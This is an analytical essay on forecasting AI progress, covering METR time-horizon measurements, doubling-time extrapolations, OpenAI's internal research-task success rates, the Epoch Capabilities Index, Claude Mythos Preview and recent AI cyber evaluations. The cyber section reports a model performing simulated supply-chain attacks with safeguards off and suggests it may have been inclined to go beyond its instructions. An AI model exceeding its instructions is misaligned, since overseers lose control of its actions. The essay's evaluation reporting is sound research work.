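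LeCun's preferred alternative also shows how loose the paradigm assumption is. He favours world models, neural networks that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. These would still rely on learning and computation, so their success probably wouldn't violate DeepMind's assumption as Albanie explained it. But safety researchers might lose models that write out their reasoning in English, which some of their current methods depend on.

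Ord disagrees about the pace of progress, writing in 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Measurements so far can't test this forecast, but it is consistent with the scaling of post-training, where the cheapest increases should be over by then. Marcus adds that shortages of chips and energy could end the current run of growth, since few things keep doubling for long. The opposing view is that larger training runs, falling prices and new algorithmic ideas will make up the difference, as reasoning models did when returns on pretraining disappointed. If Ord is right, DeepMind's paradigm assumption could still hold, because progress can slow without slowing to an indefinite crawl, but the near dates that the labs gave for powerful AI would be less likely to hold.

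## Task horizons and what they imply for dates

If Ord is right about a slowdown, the labs' nearer dates for powerful AI are probably too early. Most benchmarks can't be used to judge how near powerful AI is, because nobody knows what score on a science test would correspond to it. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work, which looks easier to project. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI mentions tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, so one way to estimate a date is to extend METR's trend until it reaches weeks. That requires deciding which trend to extend and what it would mean for a model to complete tasks that long, and both are hard to settle.

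### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that it updates from time to time. The procedure has five steps:

1. Assemble more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest take many hours.
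2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and record the geometric mean of the successful times. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
3. Give the model tools and software that lets it act step by step, then run it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time.
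5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, H is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. The 80% horizon is H × 4^(−1/b).

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's first results for GPT-5 as a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 27% for an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could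 ruin the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, though people often misread it as how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

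### The series so far

In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks and the calculation with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and repaired or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. When METR re-estimated 14 models, GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
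|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

The first two values come from the January release. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a term that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less (METR, 2026). Even allowing for an error of that size, the table shows roughly a twelvefold increase in a year.

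The same post warned that such choices matter more as models solve most of the suite. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the best models were failing fewer and fewer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the revised suite "nearly saturated" soon after its release. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

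METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure Mythos precisely. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to a report in The Decoder summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR described the Mythos result as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and it now marks every value above 16 hours as unreliable. The interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or 2.7 doublings, so the result is consistent with either almost no progress since Opus 4.6 or a very large gain. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

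By September METR was relying on other evidence. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported METR's new results on tasks much longer than those in the old suite.

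With the new tasks, METR could measure the strongest models again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could finish was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and said that the trend might have sped up since 2024. Using the revised suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but only 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates were longer than 89 days. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Anthropic both estimated about four months, and METR's November figure was 3.6 months, or about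 110 days.

Part of the disagreement is about which years to include. GPT-2 and GPT-3 help show that the trend is old, but they are weak evidence about how fast reasoning models improve. A fit that starts in 2024 avoids that problem but relies on fewer models, and the newest of them have the least certain horizons. If the suite overstates the latest horizons, the estimated doubling time will be too short.

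METR fits an exponential, which assumes a constant doubling time. In 2025 it also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, and both fitted the data much worse. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of the trend bending, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a reasonable defence, but a doubling time that fell from seven months to three or four is hard to reconcile with a constant exponential. Anyone extending the trend has to decide whether the faster pace will last.

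*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that the faster growth in time horizons would not last. It put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of the labs' spending on computation. Epoch AI had given much the same reason for expecting the cheap gains to end. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year and so shows no slowdown yet, though the prediction also covers 2027.

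Independent evidence supports METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing better than its estimates of how long they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a separate set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. But it put GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's value, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's value. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to work such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

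### From a trend to a date

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time gives the time from February 2026 until a model reaches that horizon.

| Doubling time | Basis | One working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's data since 2024, as of January 2026 | January 2027 |
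| 110 days | METR's update of November 2026 | March 2027 |
| 122 days | Readings of about four months, spring 2026 | May 2027 |
| 207 days | METR's 2025 paper, data since 2019 | April 2028 |

All four rows use the same starting model and target task length, but the first and last dates are 15 months apart. The fastest trend gives a date within the window Anthropic set for powerful AI in its March 2025 web post, while the slowest gives a date about a year after that window.

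Errors in the starting point usually matter less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 20% shorter, the date would slip by a third of a doubling time, or about one month on the fastest trend and two on the slowest. Larger errors do matter. Extrapolating from WeirdML's 38 hours at its own doubling time would put a horizon of one working month in December 2026.

METR's November results allow a rough check on these trends. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. By then the 89-day trend predicted a horizon of 62 hours, the 122-day trend 40 hours, and the 207-day trend 24 hours. METR put Astra's horizon at "about a work week", or roughly 40 hours, which matches the 122-day trend. The comparison is imprecise because METR measured Astra on different tasks and gave only a loose figure, but the result still makes the old 207-day trend look too slow. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months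 from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach a working month in April 2027.

That wouldn't make the model powerful AI. Anthropic's definition also requires abilities that METR's software tasks barely test, such as Nobel-level work in most disciplines. Time horizons don't quite measure the requirement to work for days or weeks either. They measure how long a task takes a person, so a model could finish a month-long task in an afternoon and then fail to keep a different project on course for a week.

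The people METR pays also start each task without knowing the project, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor, as METR puts it. A task that takes them a month might take a week for someone who already knows the project, so a model with a one-month horizon could not necessarily replace a month of an experienced employee's work. It would show that models can sometimes finish very large, well-specified technical projects without help. That would be remarkable, and it would remove one of the more obvious reasons for thinking powerful AI is far away.

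### Reliability and tidy tasks

Critics have had two main complaints about the graph since METR first published it. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus wrote that only parts of it made sense and that an intriguing graph need not mean very much. Critics still share his complaint that 50% success is too low a standard.

How much this matters depends on who checks the work. The page that carries Marcus's later essay on Mythos includes a distinction between two settings. A 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is transformative for a programmer who can run an agent, keep the good results and throw the rest away. A company that sends the output straight to a customer may need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. AI research inside a lab is mostly like the programmer's setting, as long as checking an answer takes much less work than producing it.

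METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects a similar trend at stricter standards. If so, requiring an 80% success rate delays the dates but doesn't change the growth rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a given task length at 80% about ten months after reaching it at 50%.

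Some sceptics have also underestimated growth in the 80% horizon. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress whose curve reached four hours at the end of that year. The commenter couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear in time. None did in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours on METR's revised suite in early 2026, a few months later than the scenario's curve.

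The second complaint is about the tasks. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin pointed to a result that METR had published but not emphasised. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test, and split them into a messier and a cleaner half. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argued that this half was more realistic and that METR should have made its result the headline.

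METR largely accepts the facts. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on messier ones, and that their performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. A program might accept code that passes every test but is hard to maintain. METR objects only to reading the graph as a chart of which jobs AI can do, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

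Witkin's graph came from the 2025 paper, which tested models with horizons of under two hours at best, so the 30% figure is out of date for current models. His argument about the slope is still unresolved. If messy work improves at the same pace from a lower start, dates based on the graph are too early by a fixed amount, but if it improves more slowly, the error grows every year. METR's original suite could provide little evidence about this for long tasks, because it contained few of them and included only tasks that a program could score.

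### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In the autumn of 2026, the labs began to publish how often agents succeed at work done by the labs' own employees. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate.

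A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. October's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

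These rates are far below what a casual reader would infer from METR's graph. Two days later, Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the rates show the graphs to be "badly misleading" about both current abilities and future growth. He estimated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised it to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. For Google, he estimated about nine minutes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

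Naam compared these figures with the METR graph's predictions. METR hasn't tested every model, so he used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' respective figures. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied, so the gap was widening.

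Some of the gap arises because METR's hours are those of a skilled person new to the task, while a lab presumably estimates how long its own researchers would take. Naam acknowledges that METR knew about this and that the difference could be as large as tenfold. Dividing his ratios by ten still leaves models three or four times worse at real work than the graph implies, a gap that is large but not shocking given what METR had already said about messy tasks.

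His claim about growth matters more, because continued growth can make up for a fixed gap. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's November pace. If AI improves far more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, making up that factor could take many years.

OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough test. The table below shows the results of fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two percentages, with two-to-four-hour tasks counted as 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours.

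| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trend at a 35% success rate, but hardly at all at 80%. Naam's finding of slow growth is therefore probably right for the standard he chose, though someone using a lower one could report from the same data that real work was keeping pace. The bottom row is the least certain because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. OpenAI's March curve was steeper than its October one, contrary to METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates grow together.

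One possible reason is that short tasks in a real workplace often fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose a tenth of all requests are impossible because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. An agent must then succeed at 89% of the others to score 80% overall. On a curve shaped like GPT-5's, that would cut the measured 80% horizon by more than half, but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. Better models might not fix such failures. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove them, and he says it changes none of his overall conclusions. However, the 80% horizon is very sensitive to how common such failures are.

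Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise. If researchers learned which tasks suited the agents, the figures exaggerate the improvement. The figures could also understate it, because people tend to give harder work to agents they trust more, and OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. METR gives every model the same tasks partly to avoid this problem. That makes a fixed suite better for measuring change in the models, although company data better measure their usefulness.

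Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether growth is slow. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data, an omission Naam calls irresponsible. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The case for slow growth in real work therefore relies on a few months of data from one company, at one success rate.

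OpenAI's data are still a reason to expect later dates. If the 50% horizon on its own research tasks was about 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it will reach a working month in the spring of 2029, about two years later than METR's recent trends imply for benchmark tasks. This estimate has every weakness of the four percentages behind it. It also sets a harder target, because it is based on messy tasks in a real lab. But it seems a better guide than METR's graph to when agents could take over month-long research projects.

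Kinniment and colleagues published their report on the same day as Naam's essay, and the two agree on one point. METR had added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

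Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, and OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on AI systems that could do such work. A model might complete a week's worth of programming and still fail to propose a useful test. METR can estimate a doubling time for the programming, but it can't project progress on evaluation design if every design fails.

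## Whether progress has been continuous

Anyone who extends METR's trend to a future date assumes that progress will continue smoothly. Google DeepMind's agenda rests on a broader assumption, that AI's general capabilities won't jump out of proportion to the work that goes into them. The lab relies on this assumption to catch its mistakes one generation of models at a time.

### Four kinds of smoothness

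Shah and colleagues define approximate continuity relative to inputs, not time. They add in a footnote that a sufficiently drastic acceleration of capabilities relative to those inputs would also count as a jump. Without the footnote, the premise would still hold if capabilities rose very steeply but without a jump, which would be just as dangerous.

People who argue about continuity often mean different things by it:

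- **Smoothness in inputs** means that similar increases in computation, research effort and data bring similar gains. This is Google DeepMind's premise.
- **Smoothness in calendar time** means that capabilities rise at a steady rate from month to month. OpenAI's version of the premise needs some of this.
- **Smoothness in an aggregate index** means that a combined score from many tests has no sudden steps.
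- **Smoothness in a single ability** means that models get better at one kind of task by degrees.

Progress can have one of these properties without the others. If a lab releases nothing for a year and then trains a model with ten times the computation, capabilities jump in calendar time but perhaps not relative to inputs. If a model suddenly becomes good at finding software flaws and improves at nothing else, an index of 40 benchmarks will hardly move.

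### The evidence Google DeepMind gave

Shah and colleagues first argue from the history of technology that when many people work on a problem, the work splits into smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. They cite a search by Katja Grace and colleagues for sudden leaps in other technologies, which found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because it took such a wide search to find these, Grace concluded that the chance of such a leap in AI was fairly low.

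The evidence from AI itself is mostly about averages over many tasks. One study predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Another predicted scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 points, so a model forecast to score 50% could score 30% or 70%.

Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Researchers call abilities "emergent" when small models lack them and larger ones suddenly have them. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases where accuracy rose from guessing to more than 90% between one model and the next, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect. In both cases, the larger model used roughly ten times as much training computation as the previous one,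 which is a large gap.

Some emergence may come from how researchers score tests. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, a model that is steadily getting closer will score zero until it gets there. Giving partial credit often turns the sudden jump into a gradual rise. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this argument's weakness. The exact answer is often what people care about, and researchers may pick the smoother measure only after seeing the jump.

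Shah and colleagues also noted that the studies could mislead because most of them vary a model's size while keeping the surrounding software fixed. If someone outside the lab found a better way to prompt or equip a model already on sale, all its users could gain abilities that nobody had tested. The researchers still judged the overall evidence "relatively robust", which seems fair for averages but seems to overstate the evidence for individual abilities.

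### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best public measure for testing whether progress has been continuous since then. It combined nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A simple average wouldn't work, because old models were never run on the new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones.

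The index instead gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and finds the values that best explain all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index of mathematics questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one link the two, so the index can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

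The formula explains some of the abrupt jumps in scores on single tests. On a test with a = 1 and b = 0, four models with evenly spaced abilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3 would score 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%.

The index is a limited test of continuity. It describes each model with one number, which can hide a leap in one field. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 overall but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, so the index can't reveal small jumps. Finally, ten points near 160 may not be as big an advance as ten points near 130.

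### The record since 2023

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models released up to June 2026. The table compares some of the records with that line.

| Model | Date | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
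| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 |

The last two scores come from later editions of the index, which can differ from earlier ones by about a point. From o1-mini to Fable 5, every record was within about two points of the line, which is less than two months of progress. The line was fitted to those models, so they would be somewhat close to it anyway, but Astra came out after the fit and was also near the line.

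The exception is the second half of 2024, when the record rose 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. That was a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate of about eight points a year, and extending that trend from June would have predicted about 134 for December. Even at the faster pace since then, roughly 15 points a year, it was ten months of progress. The rise came in two steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, each of at least six points. No later record up to June 2026 beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

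The shared record also looks smoother than any one company's progress, because different labs set it at different times. Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the record by less than a point in June 2026, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was already close. But Fable 5 scored almost five points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Anthropic tests its safety methods on its own models, so it has to cope with larger jumps than those in the public record.

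Releases are also unevenly spaced. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Research inside the labs presumably continued during GPT-4's lead, even though the top public score barely rose.

### Whether a faster trend counts as a jump

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, one of its two analyses of the change of pace, fitted two connected straight lines and found that the best place for the bend was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of nearly 90%. The evidence for some change was fairly good, but its size and date were uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI didn't compare the bend with a smooth exponential curve.

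Because the two lines had to meet, this method could detect a change in slope but not a sudden jump in level. That may be partly why it dated the change to five months before the first reasoning model. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, a separate line for reasoning models did best. It started from a higher level than the old line and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested this was because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

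The two lines in Epoch AI's later update show the size of the jump. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, or four at the new one.

A steeper slope alone isn't strong evidence against Google DeepMind's premise. Once a few models have established the new pace, a lab can plan for it as well as it could for the old one. The inputs may also have started growing faster, as labs expanded reinforcement learning from a very small base.

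The shift to a higher level is harder to dismiss. Shah and colleagues thought it unlikely, but possible, that a radically different training technique would appear within the current paradigm and beat existing methods by a discontinuous margin. Reasoning models look like a mild case of this. Anyone planning on the old trend would have been unprepared for them, though they didn't take AI from hopeless to reliable across the board.

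The deeper problem is that nobody can plot the index against all the inputs the premise names. Computation can be measured at least roughly, but research effort can't, and researchers usually infer its results from whatever computation fails to explain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this method to estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a new idea suddenly doubled what a lab could get from its chips, the method would count it as rapid software progress. A defender of the premise could then say that research effort must have risen, and almost no evidence could count against the premise.

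Testing the premise requires an independent measure of effort, such as spending on research or the hours that people and AI systems put into it. Samuel Albanie accepted part of this when he told Filan that the approach relies on "very careful measurement" of what models can contribute to research. Without such figures, the index tests whether progress has been smooth over time, which is evidence about the premise only if inputs have grown steadily. Total computing capacity has grown roughly steadily. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

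### Why single benchmarks rise so fast

Progress on single benchmarks looks much less smooth than progress on the index. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models.

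FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The comparison isn't exact because Epoch AI had meanwhile found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Some of the early failures may have been caused by errors in the problems, but hardly enough to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

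Such rises can happen without a sudden change in the models. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single error ruins it. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of finishing is p^50. The table shows five generations of an imaginary model, each making half as many errors as the one before.

| Generation | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
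| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 94% | 73% |

The model improves at a constant rate, but its score on the 50-step task barely changes at first and then rises sharply. The example is too simple, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it shows why scores on a benchmark made of long tasks can stay near zero for years and then climb to a high level within months.

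Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in late July 2026, the only useful score between the first and the latest. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which the index's formula is a straight line, the best score rose about 1.1 units a month up to July and 1.0 afterwards. In percentage points, the same scores look like a sharp acceleration, with a rise of 30 points in the first four months and 33 in the next six weeks. Three scores can't establish a trend, especially when the first is so near zero, but these are consistent with steady improvement.

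The same benchmark also illustrates the warning about surrounding software. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, ARC Prize tested it again with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in context, and it scored 99.9%. The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it. A lab that tested Astra only in the standard way would have badly underestimated it.

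None of these results clearly exceeds the limits that Shah and colleagues set on sudden gains, since the known ARC-AGI-3 scores passed through 30% and 63% with the same software. But the steps were large and came quickly. Shah and colleagues also say that the risks they worry about most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably. Such plans are like the 50-step task, so a lab could have little warning of the danger even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

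### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump by a single model in early 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic's own version of the ECI includes internal tests and unreleased models. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, on this version, Mythos represented about six months of progress in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

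Anthropic's estimate of how much steeper its trend had become depended heavily on where it placed the change in slope. The new slope was 1.9 times the old one if the change started at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it started at Opus 4.6, one model later. Because shifting the start by one model changes the result so much, the estimate mostly reflects a single model.

Mythos looked ordinary on Epoch AI's public index, so Gary Marcus could cite the index to reassure people. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos when Todd wrote, but an outside estimate put it at about 161. Epoch AI's trend for that week was 159.6, so Mythos would have been about five weeks ahead of the trend. The estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent check, and Todd thought it was slightly too high.

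The two accounts can largely be reconciled. Opus 4.6 had a public score of 155.0, below the record at the time. A rise from 155 to 161 is about five months of progress at the industry's pace, close to what Anthropic's index showed. This was a big step for Anthropic, but much of it took the company from behind its rivals to slightly ahead of them. The choice of tests may also matter. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and work by agents, where Mythos was strongest.

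METR's results support the case for a jump in that kind of work. Todd put Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon at about an hour and expected about six hours from Mythos if Anthropic's index was a good guide. METR measured about four hours, which was still two doublings in two months, when one doubling had been taking about four months.

Todd considered four explanations. The first was that Mythos was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up, and the second was that the company had used an unusually large amount of computation. The third was that models were learning general skills that make long tasks much easier, and the fourth was that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large.

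If he was right about the size, Mythos is a poor counterexample to Google DeepMind's premise, because its gain in capability was sudden but not large relative to the inputs. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so Anthropic would have taken about a year's worth of that growth in one step and got about half a year's worth of capability. But a price is weak evidence of a model's size, and Anthropic kept the details of the advance secret, saying only that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research.

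Todd also proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases would be above the trend too. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April, and Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. No model then beat Fable 5 until September, by which time the record was almost three points below the trend. Through the summer, at least, Mythos looked like an early arrival rather than the start of a faster trend.

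### The cyber results

The other difficult case is computer security. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the newest models were doing better on the institute's cyber tasks than its earlier trend implied. In September the institute published further results, which The Next Web reported. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before Astra.

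The nearly fivefold rise between neighbouring models could reflect a much smaller improvement at each step, because differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If the attack needed 20 correct steps in a row, success rates per step of 94% for Astra and 87% for Sol would produce a gap of that size. The figures also depend on willingness as well as skill, because nobody had asked either model to attack those targets. Astra may have been more capable, more inclined to go beyond its instructions, or both.

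Results may also exceed an old trend line because the line was fitted to years of slower progress. Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024, so a fit that included earlier models would have underestimated later ones on either measure. If cyber ability sped up in the same way, the institute's results would reflect the same acceleration rather than a separate jump. The results can't show whether cyber ability then improved faster than other abilities.

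Some signs outside the tests suggest that it did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after Mythos Preview. In November, Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that hadn't yet reached users. So a model from outside the leading labs could do serious offensive work seven months after Mythos.

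A leap in one skill is consistent with Google DeepMind's premise because other skills should become bottlenecks. An attacker who can find flaws still has to choose a target, get in, avoid detection and profit from it. The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) linked to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5. A bottleneck would explain why more flaws were found without more incidents, but so would defenders having better access to the models, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

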